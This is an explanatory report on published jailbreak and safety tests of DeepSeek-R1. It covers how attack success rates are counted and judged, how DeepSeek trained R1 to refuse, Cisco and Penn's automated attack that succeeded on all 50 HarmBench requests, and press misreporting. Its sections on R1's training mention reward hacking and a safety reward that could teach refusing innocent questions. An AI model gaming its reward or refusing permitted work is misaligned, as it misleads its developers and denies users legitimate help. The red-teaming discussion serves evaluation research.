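# Third-party jailbreak and safety testing of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

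## What was tested, and how is resistance to jailbreaks measured?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. It is a reasoning model, which means it works through a question in writing before it answers. Users can read this working, called the reasoning trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and published its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, the same day. The weights are under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the model. DeepSeek (2025) advertised performance on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time.

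DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes a last stage of training meant to make R1 more helpful and more harmless. Soon after the release, security researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated attack on R1 with 50 harmful requests, and R1 complied with all 50. Whether this means the harmlessness training had no effect depends on which system the researchers tested, what they asked it and how they counted its answers. The published tests of R1 differ on all three points.

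### The bare model and the hosted service

Anyone with enough computing hardware can download R1's weights and run the model without a filter. People can also use DeepSeek's own service, which opened on the day of the release. There the company adds a risk control system that checks flagged conversations and withdraws unsafe answers. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper recommends that developers who build on the weights set up a similar filter. Other companies host the model too. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek R1 (0528)* page, for instance, lists a later version both as a managed service and as a model that customers deploy themselves.

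*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a widely used framework for testing such attacks, distinguishes model-level defences, which change the model itself, from system-level defences, which are added around it. R1's harmlessness training is a model-level defence, and DeepSeek's filter is a system-level one. If a tester sends a harmful request to the hosted service and gets no answer, the training may have worked, or the filter may have withdrawn something dangerous that the model wrote. The two can look the same from outside. Testing the model without the filter removes that ambiguity, but it does not show what a visitor to DeepSeek's website could obtain.

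The same problem affects comparisons between companies. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper acknowledges that the scores for other developers' models in DeepSeek's own safety tables reflect both the model and any external controls its developer applies. Comparing those scores with R1's score without such controls may be fair for someone choosing a product to offer customers, but it is a poor way to judge how well each company trained its model.

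### Which R1?

DeepSeek also announced an updated model, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025, again with open weights. In a description quoted by SemiAnalysis, the company called the release a "minor version upgrade" and attributed the gains to more computing power and new methods in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from large amounts of text. Models also learn to refuse requests during post-training, so a result for the January version may not hold for the May one.

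On 21 August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, a single model with a "thinking" mode and a "non-thinking" mode. V3.1 is a successor to R1 rather than a version of it. According to DeepSeek's model card, V3.1's thinking mode gives answers of comparable quality to R1-0528's in less time, and DeepSeek built V3.1 from the original V3 base checkpoint, from which it had also trained R1. DeepSeek-V3 is the company's non-reasoning chat model from December 2024. It is the closest available comparison for R1 because the two share a base model. If they respond differently to harmful requests, the most likely cause is what DeepSeek did after the base model was complete.

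All of these models predate the V4 preview that DeepSeek released in April 2026. But their published weights are still in circulation, and a filter or patch that DeepSeek adds to its own service doesn't change the copies other people already have.

### Requests, refusals and judges

A direct request is a harmful request put plainly. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an attack as a transformation that turns a harmful prompt P into a new prompt P′. A direct request is the special case in which the transformation leaves P unchanged.

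A tester can score the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak and take the difference. If a model answers 90% of them in both conditions, it has hardly learned to refuse, and the jailbreak adds nothing. A model that answers 5% of direct requests and 90% of jailbroken ones has learned to refuse, but the jailbreak gets past most of its refusals. These two models would reflect very differently on a developer's harmlessness training, yet they would look the same in a test that reports only the jailbroken rate.

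A model can respond harmlessly by declining the request (a refusal) or by discussing the subject, warning of the danger and leaving out anything usable. DeepSeek's in-house tests label these two kinds of reply separately. Most jailbreak studies nonetheless treat safety and refusal as the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues note that other researchers increasingly question this practice.

A judge decides whether each answer counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a language model or a simple program that searches for particular words, and it usually gives each answer a 1 if the attack worked or a 0 if it did not. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer, although researchers calculate this share from the scores in different ways, as the counting rules below show.

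Chouldechova and colleagues stress the difference between the judge and the standard it stands in for. A tester wants to know whether a careful expert would decide that an answer breaks a stated policy, but has to rely on a judge that is often unreliable and whose mistakes distort the measured rate.

Those mistakes can be large. *PandaGuard* (2025), a systematic comparison of attacks, defences and judges, found that a rule-based judge, based mainly on detecting refusal phrases, gave significantly higher attack success rates than the language-model judges across every category of harm and type of attack. Cohen's kappa for agreement between the two kinds of judge was between 0.071 and 0.126, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A likely reason is that a reply can contain no stock refusal phrases and still be harmless.

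A judge's errors also may not cancel out when the same judge scores two models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 40 out of 100 requests. If the judge misses ten of those answers from the model that writes longer responses and none from the other, the reported rates are 30% and 40%, and the first model looks safer than it is. This is a practical concern for models like R1, which may write a long reasoning trace before each answer.

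### HarmBench

Many tests of R1 take their requests from HarmBench. The full set holds 510 harmful "behaviours", of which 400 are text and 110 pair a request with an image. Tests of text models use the 400, or a sample of them. Mazeika and colleagues divide these by form:

| Type of request | Number | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A short, self-contained harmful request |
| Contextual | 100 | A passage of background and a harmful request that refers to it |
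| Copyright | 100 | A request to reproduce protected text |

The requests also fall into seven subject categories: cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation and disinformation, harassment and bullying, illegal activities, and general harm.

Mazeika and colleagues summarised the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote HarmBench's requests by hand for behaviour that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed or altered requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. They also wanted many of the requests to ask for more than a search engine provides. In a small check, one of them searched Google for 20 requests from each of three sets. The searches could satisfy about half of the requests from two older sets and none of HarmBench's contextual requests.

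A quarter of the set's text requests concern copyright, and a reproduced song lyric counts as much as instructions for a weapon in the overall score. Two models with the same total could therefore pose quite different dangers, so the results by category matter more than the total.

Under HarmBench's scoring rule, an answer counts as a success for the attacker if it exhibits the harmful behaviour or is clearly an attempt at it. Malicious code counts even if it would not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its competence, since otherwise a weak model would look safe because it was bad at the task. As a result, a HarmBench score does not measure how much an answer would help a criminal.

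For most requests, the official judge is a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B, a fairly small language model, that the HarmBench team trained further for this task. For copyright requests, a program compares the answer with digital fingerprints of the protected text and records a success only if that text appears. This stricter standard partly explains why the HarmBench team found relatively low success rates for copyright requests.

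Testers do not always follow HarmBench's official method. When DeepSeek ran the benchmark, it found the Llama judge unreliable, and the *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. HarmBench also fixes the length of the text being judged at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because under older scoring methods length alone could change the success rate by up to 30%. R1's reasoning trace can run well past 512 tokens before the answer begins, so testers have to choose a new limit and decide whether the judge should read the trace or only the final answer.

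For HarmBench's first results, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 methods, including plain direct requests, against 33 models and defences. Every model was weak against at least one attack, and every attack had a low success rate on at least one model. Researchers would therefore have expected some attack to work on R1. How often it worked and how much effort it took are more informative than whether it worked at all.

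### How the counting rule changes the result

Suppose two testers use the same attack on the same model, and each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others. The first tester makes one attempt per request and reports an attack success rate of about 20%. The second makes 20 attempts per request and counts the request as broken if any of them succeeds. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so the second tester reports a success rate of about 99%.

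Some requests are easier to break than others. A one-attempt rate of 20% could also arise because a fifth of the requests succeed every time and the rest never do, in which case the rate over 20 attempts would still be 20%. A one-attempt rate of 20% is therefore compatible with anything from 20% to 99% over 20 attempts, depending on how the successes are spread across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this spread depends on the settings. On 100 harmful prompts, raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) greatly changed the distribution of success across prompts, but left the average one-attempt rate mostly flat until the highest values.

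Both counting rules appear in work on R1. HarmBench defines the attack success rate as the percentage of test cases, meaning individual attack prompts, that bring out the behaviour. Cisco defines it as the percentage of behaviours "for which jailbreaks were found", so a behaviour can count even if many attempts failed before one succeeded. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that PAIR, one of the more efficient automated attacks, can require up to 60 answers from the target model for a single request.

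Both rules are valid. The many-attempt rate describes the prospects of a patient attacker, who needs only one attempt to work. The one-attempt rate is closer to the experience of someone who copies a jailbreak from a website and tries it once. Comparing one rate with the other is an error, which Chouldechova and colleagues liken to judging two medical treatments by three-year survival for the first and two-year survival for the second.

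Small technical choices also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied only details that a competent researcher might set either way. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. When they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's text, the rate fell to 47%. Small samples add further uncertainty. If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, and some published evaluations use as few as 40 or 50 requests. A ten-point gap between two models, from separate tests of that size, may not reflect a real difference in resistance.

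Any figure for R1 therefore depends on which version the testers ran and whether it was the bare model or a hosted service. It also depends on whether they sent direct requests or jailbreaks, how many jailbreak attempts they made per request, and who or what judged the answers.

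## How was R1 trained to refuse harmful requests?

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base in four steps. First, it fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked examples to make its reasoning readable. Second, it used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. This round rewarded correct answers to mathematics, coding, science and logic problems with checkable solutions, and reasoning that stayed in one language. Third, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again on all of them. Fourth, it ran a second round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

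The third step started again from the base model, so the first round of reinforcement learning could affect R1's refusals only through the examples the earlier model had written. R1 therefore learned to refuse mostly in the last two steps, and only the fourth had an explicit reward for safe answers.

### Two reward models

DeepSeek trained two more language models, called reward models, to score R1's answers to general questions, because a program can't check whether an answer is harmless as easily as it can check whether the answer to an equation is right.

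To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model learned to score the preferred answer higher. DeepSeek asked V3 to consider whether an answer was correct, helpful, relevant and concise. The instructions for these comparisons, which DeepSeek has published, do not mention harm.

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under the company's safety guidelines. The reward model scores each response individually.

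For the reinforcement learning itself, DeepSeek reports using 66,000 general questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. Each question belonged to one set, and only that set's reward model scored the answers, so R1 was not penalized for harmful answers to helpfulness questions. This works well if DeepSeek sorted the questions cleanly, but if some helpfulness questions asked for something dangerous, the training would have rewarded R1 for complying. DeepSeek has not published the questions, so outsiders cannot check whether any did.

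DeepSeek used the helpfulness reward model to score only the final summary that follows the reasoning trace, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but used the safety reward model to score the whole response, including the trace. The safety model was therefore supposed to give a lower score if R1 worked out a dangerous procedure in its trace, even if it then declined to share it.

This check could have been weaker on very long responses. DeepSeek trained the reward models on texts of up to 8,192 tokens but set no length limit when using them to score R1, whose responses could run to 32,768 tokens. This probably did not matter often for harmful requests, since the general examples in the third step averaged only about 1,400 tokens.

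DeepSeek gives the total reward in the last stage as a sum:

Reward = Reward(reasoning) + Reward(general) + Reward(language)

The first term applies to problems with checkable answers. The second is the score from whichever reward model matches the question, plus a reward for following the required format. The third is the share of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language. For a harmlessness question, the safety score is the main term.

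### How scores changed the model

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and GRPO compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other 15. The result is the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage applies to every token of the response, so a safe answer's reasoning trace becomes more likely along with its conclusion.

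Suppose the safety reward model gives 1 to a safe answer and 0 to an unsafe one, and ignore the format and language rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are safe, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each safe answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each unsafe answer has about −0.58. The same calculation for other groups gives these values:

| Safe answers out of 16 | Advantage of each safe answer | Advantage of each unsafe answer |
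|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | no signal | – |

When all 16 answers are safe, every reward equals the mean, so the only remaining influence is a small penalty that GRPO applies when the model drifts too far from an earlier copy of itself. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a request it already refuses reliably. If it answers a request safely 99% of the time, all 16 answers will be safe in about 85% of groups. At 90%, that falls to about 19%.

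R1 had probably learned to refuse some harmful requests before the last stage of training began. It may have already handled many of the 12,000 harmlessness questions safely, in which case those questions taught it little. Most of the learning would have come from requests that R1 sometimes answered and sometimes declined.

If a jailbreak works every time, as in the top row of the table, all 16 answers are unsafe and GRPO has no safe answer to reinforce. So even if DeepSeek included jailbreaks in the training, R1 could have learned very little from the most effective ones, unless other training had first made it refuse them at least occasionally.

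The example assumes that the safety score is always 0 or 1, but a reward model can also produce values in between, and DeepSeek does not report whether it rounded them. Without rounding, 16 safe answers might have slightly different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify the differences. Four answers scored 0.99 and twelve scored 0.98 would get the same advantages as four scored 1 and twelve scored 0. R1 would then still have learned from requests it already refused, but it might have learned which style of refusal scored slightly higher.

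### How much harmlessness training did R1 get?

The last reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used general questions and the two reward models only in the final 400, so the harmlessness training in this stage lasted at most 400 steps.

DeepSeek trained on 32 questions per step in the earlier round and reports that it kept most of those settings in the last round. At that rate, 400 steps would use 12,800 questions. DeepSeek has not published how many of the questions concerned harmlessness.

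One possibility is that DeepSeek drew questions in proportion to the size of each dataset. The reasoning datasets hold 26,000 mathematics questions, 25,000 coding problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The 78,000 general questions bring the total to 166,000. About 7% of these are harmlessness questions, so the final 400 steps would have included roughly 900 of them.

In the second, DeepSeek uses only general questions during those steps. About 15% of them concern harmlessness, which gives roughly 2,000.

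R1 generated 16 answers to each question, so the safety reward model would have scored about 15,000 responses in the first case and 32,000 in the second. Either way, harmlessness questions would make up less than 4% of the 54,400 questions in the stage, and R1 would never have been trained on most of the 12,000 that DeepSeek had prepared. The actual number of harmlessness questions used could be higher if DeepSeek deliberately sampled them more often.

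The January version of DeepSeek's paper gives one sign that a small amount of training can still change a model's behaviour. On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 answered 63.7% correctly and DeepSeek-V3 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed R1's lower score mainly to its refusing certain questions after safety training, and stated that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training. If so, the safety training lowered R1's score by at least six percentage points. DeepSeek did not describe which questions R1 refused or publish the comparison behind the claim. Because the test consists of factual questions, the result is also weak evidence about how R1 responds to dangerous ones.

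### Why only 400 steps?

DeepSeek's explanation is reward hacking, which happens when a model finds ways to score well that its developers did not intend. If a reward model is biased towards certain kinds of answer, a model trained against it for long enough can learn to exploit the bias.

DeepSeek saw this with the helpfulness reward model. In a training run plotted in the paper, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The checkable rewards are less prone to this problem because good writing doesn't make a wrong solution to an equation correct. An expert interviewed for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* similarly said that human preferences are subjective, which makes them an imperfect target for reward-based training, while mathematics and code have answers that can be verified.

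The published evidence of reward hacking concerns the helpfulness reward, though, and DeepSeek reports no similar problem with the safety reward model. The safety reward could certainly be hacked too. A model might learn to refuse innocent questions, or to add warnings that earn a high reward while leaving the dangerous content in place. But DeepSeek does not explain why the safety reward had to share the helpfulness reward's short schedule. As far as the paper shows, a fault in the helpfulness reward limited how long R1 trained on harmlessness.

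Putting these 400 steps at the end of R1's training did have one advantage for safety, because no later stage could weaken what R1 learned in them.

### Other training that could have taught refusal

R1 may have learned many of its refusals in the third step. DeepSeek reused part of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data for writing, factual questions and other non-reasoning tasks. If the reused data included refusals of harmful requests, R1 learned to imitate them before the safety reward model scored any of its answers.

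The number of such examples is unknown. DeepSeek breaks down its roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples by subject but lists no separate category for safety. About 178,000 of them fall under "general", which includes creative writing, open-ended questions and role-playing. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, quotes DeepSeek's statement about reusing the V3 data but gives the company a score of 0 for explaining how it acquires its training data.

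Nearly all the fine-tuning examples consist of a single question and answer. DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit R1's ability to hold longer conversations. It could also mean that R1 had little training in refusing requests that emerge gradually over several messages, although DeepSeek doesn't discuss this.

The fine-tuning data matters even more for the six smaller "distilled" models DeepSeek released. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They carry the R1 name but never went through the harmlessness stage, so testing them can't show whether that stage worked.

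### What DeepSeek disclosed in January and in September

Most of these details were not public when researchers first tested R1. The January 2025 version of the paper covers the whole last stage of training in one paragraph. According to that paragraph, DeepSeek used reward models for general questions, followed the DeepSeek-V3 training process, and scored the full response for harmlessness but only the summary for helpfulness. The paper does not give the dataset sizes or the number of training steps for that stage.

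A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added details about the training data and the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments.

| | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the response scored | Whole response for safety, summary for helpfulness | The same |
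| Data for the safety reward model | Described only as similar to DeepSeek-V3's | 106,000 prompts with labelled responses |
| Harmlessness questions | No number | 12,000 |
| Length of the stage | Not given | 1,700 steps, with preference rewards in the last 400 |
| Reward hacking | Mentioned as a problem with a different method that DeepSeek abandoned | Shown for the helpfulness reward model |
| Safety test results | None | A full safety report, including jailbreak tests |
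| Jailbreaks in the training data | Not stated | Not stated |

The September version is much more informative than the January version, but its discussion of the main benchmark results leaves out the remark about Chinese SimpleQA, which was DeepSeek's most direct statement about how the safety training had changed R1. The safety report gives scores for the finished model, with and without the risk control system, but does not compare R1 before and after the harmlessness stage.

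*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, presents a commentary that faults the *Nature* paper for opaque disclosure of its training data and for limited safety evaluations. The first complaint applies to the harmlessness stage. DeepSeek does not publish the guidelines used to label responses safe or unsafe, or say who did the labelling. It publishes the safety standards that its risk control system uses, but does not say whether the same standards guided the training. It also does not report how often the safety reward model labelled a response correctly.

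DeepSeek's most important omission is whether any of the 12,000 harmlessness questions were jailbreaks, though it does state that all of its reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English. The company had considered the problem by the time it wrote its filter's instructions, which warn that users may try to get around safety rules. If the training questions were all direct requests, R1 was never rewarded for resisting a jailbreak, and any resistance it has must have carried over from learning to refuse direct requests. A high attack success rate would be stronger evidence that the training had failed if the questions included many jailbreaks.

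## What did the Cisco and University of Pennsylvania test show?

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, six researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the test in which R1 complied with all 50 harmful requests. They had picked the requests at random from HarmBench and used an automated algorithm to search for a jailbreak for each one. A request counted as broken if a single attempt succeeded. The team detected refusals automatically and had people verify the jailbreaks.

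The researchers ran every model at temperature 0. Cisco called this "the most conservative setting" and chose it to make the results reproducible. Temperature controls randomness rather than caution, although ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm, but security experts claim* took the setting to mean that the models would follow their safeguards as strictly as possible.

Cisco said the whole assessment cost less than $50. Even if all of that was spent on testing R1, each request cost less than a dollar, so cost would not stop many attackers.

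### R1 and five other models

The team ran the same algorithm on five other models and published the results in a chart. The table below gives those results, with intervals and p-values calculated from the number of requests on which the attack succeeded. Each p-value, from Fisher's exact test, is the probability of a difference from R1 at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally vulnerable.

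| Model | Requests broken, out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval | p-value against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 87–99% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 74–93% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 50–76% | about 0.000001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 24–50% | below 0.000001 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 16–40% | below 0.000001 |

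Press accounts agree on these rates except for Claude's. ITPro gave Claude 26%, the same as o1-preview, while SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* put every model other than R1 and o1-preview between 36% and 96%. ITPro's own breakdown supports a rate of 36% for Claude, with 87.5% for cybercrime and an average of about 26% for the other categories. If 8 of the 50 requests concerned cybercrime, the algorithm succeeded on 7 of those and about 11 of the other 42, or 36% overall. ITPro probably reported the average for the other categories as the overall rate by mistake.

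Succeeding on all 50 requests does not prove that the attack always works. If its true success rate were 93%, it would still succeed on all 50 about one time in forty (0.93⁵⁰ is roughly 0.027), so the 95% interval for R1 starts at about 93%. The interval covers only chance variation in which requests the team drew. It doesn't cover mistakes by the judge or the success rates of other attacks.

R1 did much worse than Gemini, Claude and o1-preview, and chance is not a plausible explanation for those gaps. The evidence that R1 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o is weaker and not conclusive. The p-value of 0.01 would normally count as significant, but the table compares R1 with five models, and the standard Bonferroni correction for five comparisons leaves the result just short of the usual threshold. The test did not show that R1 was more vulnerable than Llama. The two models differed on only 2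 of the 50 requests, and a gap of that size would appear about half the time between equally vulnerable models.

### What Cisco left out, and what the follow-up added

Cisco did not publish the jailbreak prompts, the algorithm or the number of attempts per request. It also did not say whether the team used R1 through a hosted service or ran the published weights. A reader asked in the comments how many parameters the tested version had, which matters because the distilled models also carry the R1 name. Cisco gave no success rate for direct requests, so the published results don't show how many of the 50 requests R1 would have answered without a jailbreak.

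Cisco promised a follow-up, which appeared within days. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), dated 4 February, describes the attack and links to its code. The paper has the same six authors as the original report, and Cisco (2025) described it in a monthly threat roundup as an expansion of that report.

According to the paper, the team sampled its 50 requests from HarmBench's standard set, which contains no copyright requests. This probably explains why Cisco's report mentions six categories of harm when HarmBench has seven. Copyright requests therefore cannot account for this result, though DeepSeek later used them to explain R1's low HarmBench score in its own tests. R1 refused none of the 50 requests, which is statistically compatible with it refusing up to 12 of the set's 200 under the same attack.

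HarmBench's official judge scored the answers, and the researchers then checked every apparent jailbreak by hand to remove false positives. Judging errors therefore probably didn't inflate R1's score by much, at least under HarmBench's rule, which counts even useless attempts to comply as jailbreaks. The check would not have caught harmful answers that the judge missed, but these could only have lowered the other models' rates, since R1's was already 100%.

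At the paper's standard settings, the algorithm produces 16 prompts in each of 15 rounds, or 240 per request. If the team used those settings for R1, it sent the model up to 12,000 prompts for the 50 requests and needed only one to succeed per request. R1 could have refused more than 99% of the prompts and still scored 100%. It seems unlikely that R1 refused close to that many, but the published result doesn't rule it out.

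The results for the other models show how much the number of attempts matters. Sabbaghi and colleagues also measured what happened when they sent each model one prompt per request, chosen in advance, instead of the whole pool:

| Model | One prompt per request | Whole pool of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not tested | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34–56% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 28–42% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12–18% | 64% |
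| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2–4% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 10–14% | 56% |

The one-prompt column gives the range across three versions of the attack. The last column gives the result for a version that combines them, which the team also used on R1. With one prompt per request, at least about half of the attacks on Llama failed. Attacks on R1 might have failed just as often, or almost every prompt might have worked. A one-prompt test could have shown which, but the team ran no other attacks on R1, citing limits on time and resources.

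The paper's rate for o1-preview is 56%, more than twice the 26% in the chart Cisco published four days earlier. The rates for the other four comparison models are the same in both. The team may have repeated or extended its attack on o1-preview in the meantime, although the paper's discussion of the results does not mention a change. The difference between R1 and o1-preview shrinks from 74 percentage points to 44, which is still far too large to be due to chance.

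The paper's main text calls R1 only "the recently released DeepSeek model" and does not make clear how the team accessed it. If the team used a hosted service with a filter, both the filter and the model failed, but if it ran the model without one, the test did not evaluate DeepSeek's filter.

### Does 100% mean that R1 had no working safety training?

Cisco concluded that R1 "lacks robust guardrails", which is a fair description because a cheap automated attack succeeded on every request in the sample. The result does not support some readers' conclusion that R1 had no safeguards at all.

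Sabbaghi and colleagues' own experiments include a counterexample in R2D2, a model that the HarmBench team had trained specifically to resist jailbreaks. Sabbaghi's team broke through on all 50 requests, and an older automated attack, TAP-T, also scored 100%. But an attack of the kind that R2D2's developers had trained it against scored 0%, so the safety training clearly worked against that kind of attack. The comparison with R1 is imperfect because the algorithm from Sabbaghi's team used information from inside R2D2 that it did not have for R1. TAP-T, however, needs only the model's answers.

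The same algorithm succeeded on only 1 of 50 requests against another system in the study, Cygnet, a version of a Llama model with a strict safety filter. R1's score therefore reflects a real weakness, not just an attack that works on every system. But much of Cygnet's result comes from its filter, so it is little help in judging how well a developer trained the underlying model.

### Did cheap training make R1 unsafe?

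To explain the result, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's "claimed cost-efficient training methods" might have "compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (in which a model checks its own written reasoning) and distillation. Sabbaghi and colleagues repeated the claim more briefly in their paper.

The test could not establish whether DeepSeek's training methods weakened R1's safeguards. To find out, researchers would have to train similar models with and without those methods. Cisco and Penn instead compared six finished models from five companies, which differed in their base models, their training data and the effort their developers had put into safety. Some may also have had filters. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1, would have been a much better comparison, but the team did not include it. As ITPro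 pointed out, no direct evidence links DeepSeek's training techniques to the test result.

The other models' results don't fit the explanation well either. Llama 3.1 405B did about as badly as R1 without being a reasoning model, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which is one, had the lowest attack success rate in Cisco's chart. Distillation seems an especially unlikely cause, since DeepSeek used it to make the smaller models, and that would not have changed R1 itself.

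Several readers objected at the time. One asked Cisco how confident it was, and argued that "compromised" implied DeepSeek's methods had damaged R1's safety, when the company might just have put little effort into safety. Another saw no evidence that chain-of-thought models could not have guardrails. Others pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better, and a few complained that Cisco was singling out a Chinese company for a problem common to all language models. Some regarded fewer refusals as an advantage, a disagreement about what models should do rather than what the test measured.

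A weaker version of Cisco's claim has some support: DeepSeek may have saved money partly by doing less safety work. Its harmlessness stage was short, at no more than 400 steps, and the company has not said whether it included any jailbreaks. OpenAI used adversarial data to train its o1 models to reason about safety, according to Sabbaghi and colleagues. But less safety work would mean that R1 never acquired strong safeguards, not that reinforcement learning or chain-of-thought reasoning had weakened them. More safety training could fix a lack of safeguards, whereas other developers would have reason to avoid the methods themselves if they weakened safeguards.

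Evidence from other reasoning models is mixed. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), for example, found them slightly more robust on average than similar non-reasoning models but up to 32 percentage points worse against one type of attack.

Cisco also had a commercial interest in the subject. On 15 January 2025, about two weeks before the R1 report, Cisco (2025) announced AI Defense, a product that tests companies' AI models and adds guardrails around them, due to go on sale in March. The technology came largely from Robust Intelligence, a security company Cisco had acquired in October 2024 and where several of the report's authors worked. The R1 report describes its method as similar to the one in AI Defense and urges businesses to use third-party guardrails.

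This is a better reason for caution about the parts of the report that go beyond the measurements, such as its use of cheap training to explain the results and its advice on what to buy. It does not make the measurements wrong, and outsiders can check the method using the published code.

### How the press reported the result

Cisco ran one test, using one attack on 50 requests. Many news stories described these requests as 50 tests. Tangermann wrote in Futurism that R1 had scored "a zero out of 50", under the headline *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought that R1 had failed many different kinds of test. The article did note that Llama had done almost as badly.

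The test used 50 harmful requests, and the algorithm wrote new jailbreaks for each one, but Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reported in Fortune that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts. This mistake makes R1 look weaker than the test showed, because failing to block a well-known jailbreak is worse than failing to block one of many written for a specific request. Dyos also wrote that o1-preview gave harmful responses 26% of the time, but 26% is the share of requests for which the algorithm eventually found a working jailbreak. The share of individual prompts that drew a harmful response would have been smaller.

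Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* called R1 the least secure mainstream model to undergo this type of testing. R1 had the highest attack success rate, but its lead over Llama was small enough to be due to chance. Some outlets also confused Cisco's work with separate tests by Adversa AI, a security company. Wccftech's *DeepSeek lacks filters when recommending questionable tutorials* credited the 50 tests to Adversa.

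Adversa's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, told Wired in remarks that Tangermann quoted that every model can be broken and "it's just a matter of how much effort you put in". His description of the problem is more useful than Cisco's 100% figure, which does not measure that effort.

### Cisco's later case against single-turn tests

In May 2026, Cisco itself argued that tests of this general kind are too narrow. Conley and Chang (2026) wrote in *Proprietary Problems* that single-turn attack success rates alone "may be an insufficient basis for safety and security decisions". A single-turn attack consists of one prompt and one answer, while in a multi-turn attack the attacker continues the conversation and adapts to the model's replies. Conley and Chang named HarmBench among the benchmarks that use only single turns.

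The R1 test was single-turn, even though it allowed many attempts. The algorithm could send R1 hundreds of prompts for the same request, but a jailbreak counted only if a single prompt produced the harmful answer.

Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. For eight of the models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Some of the largest changes were these:

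| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

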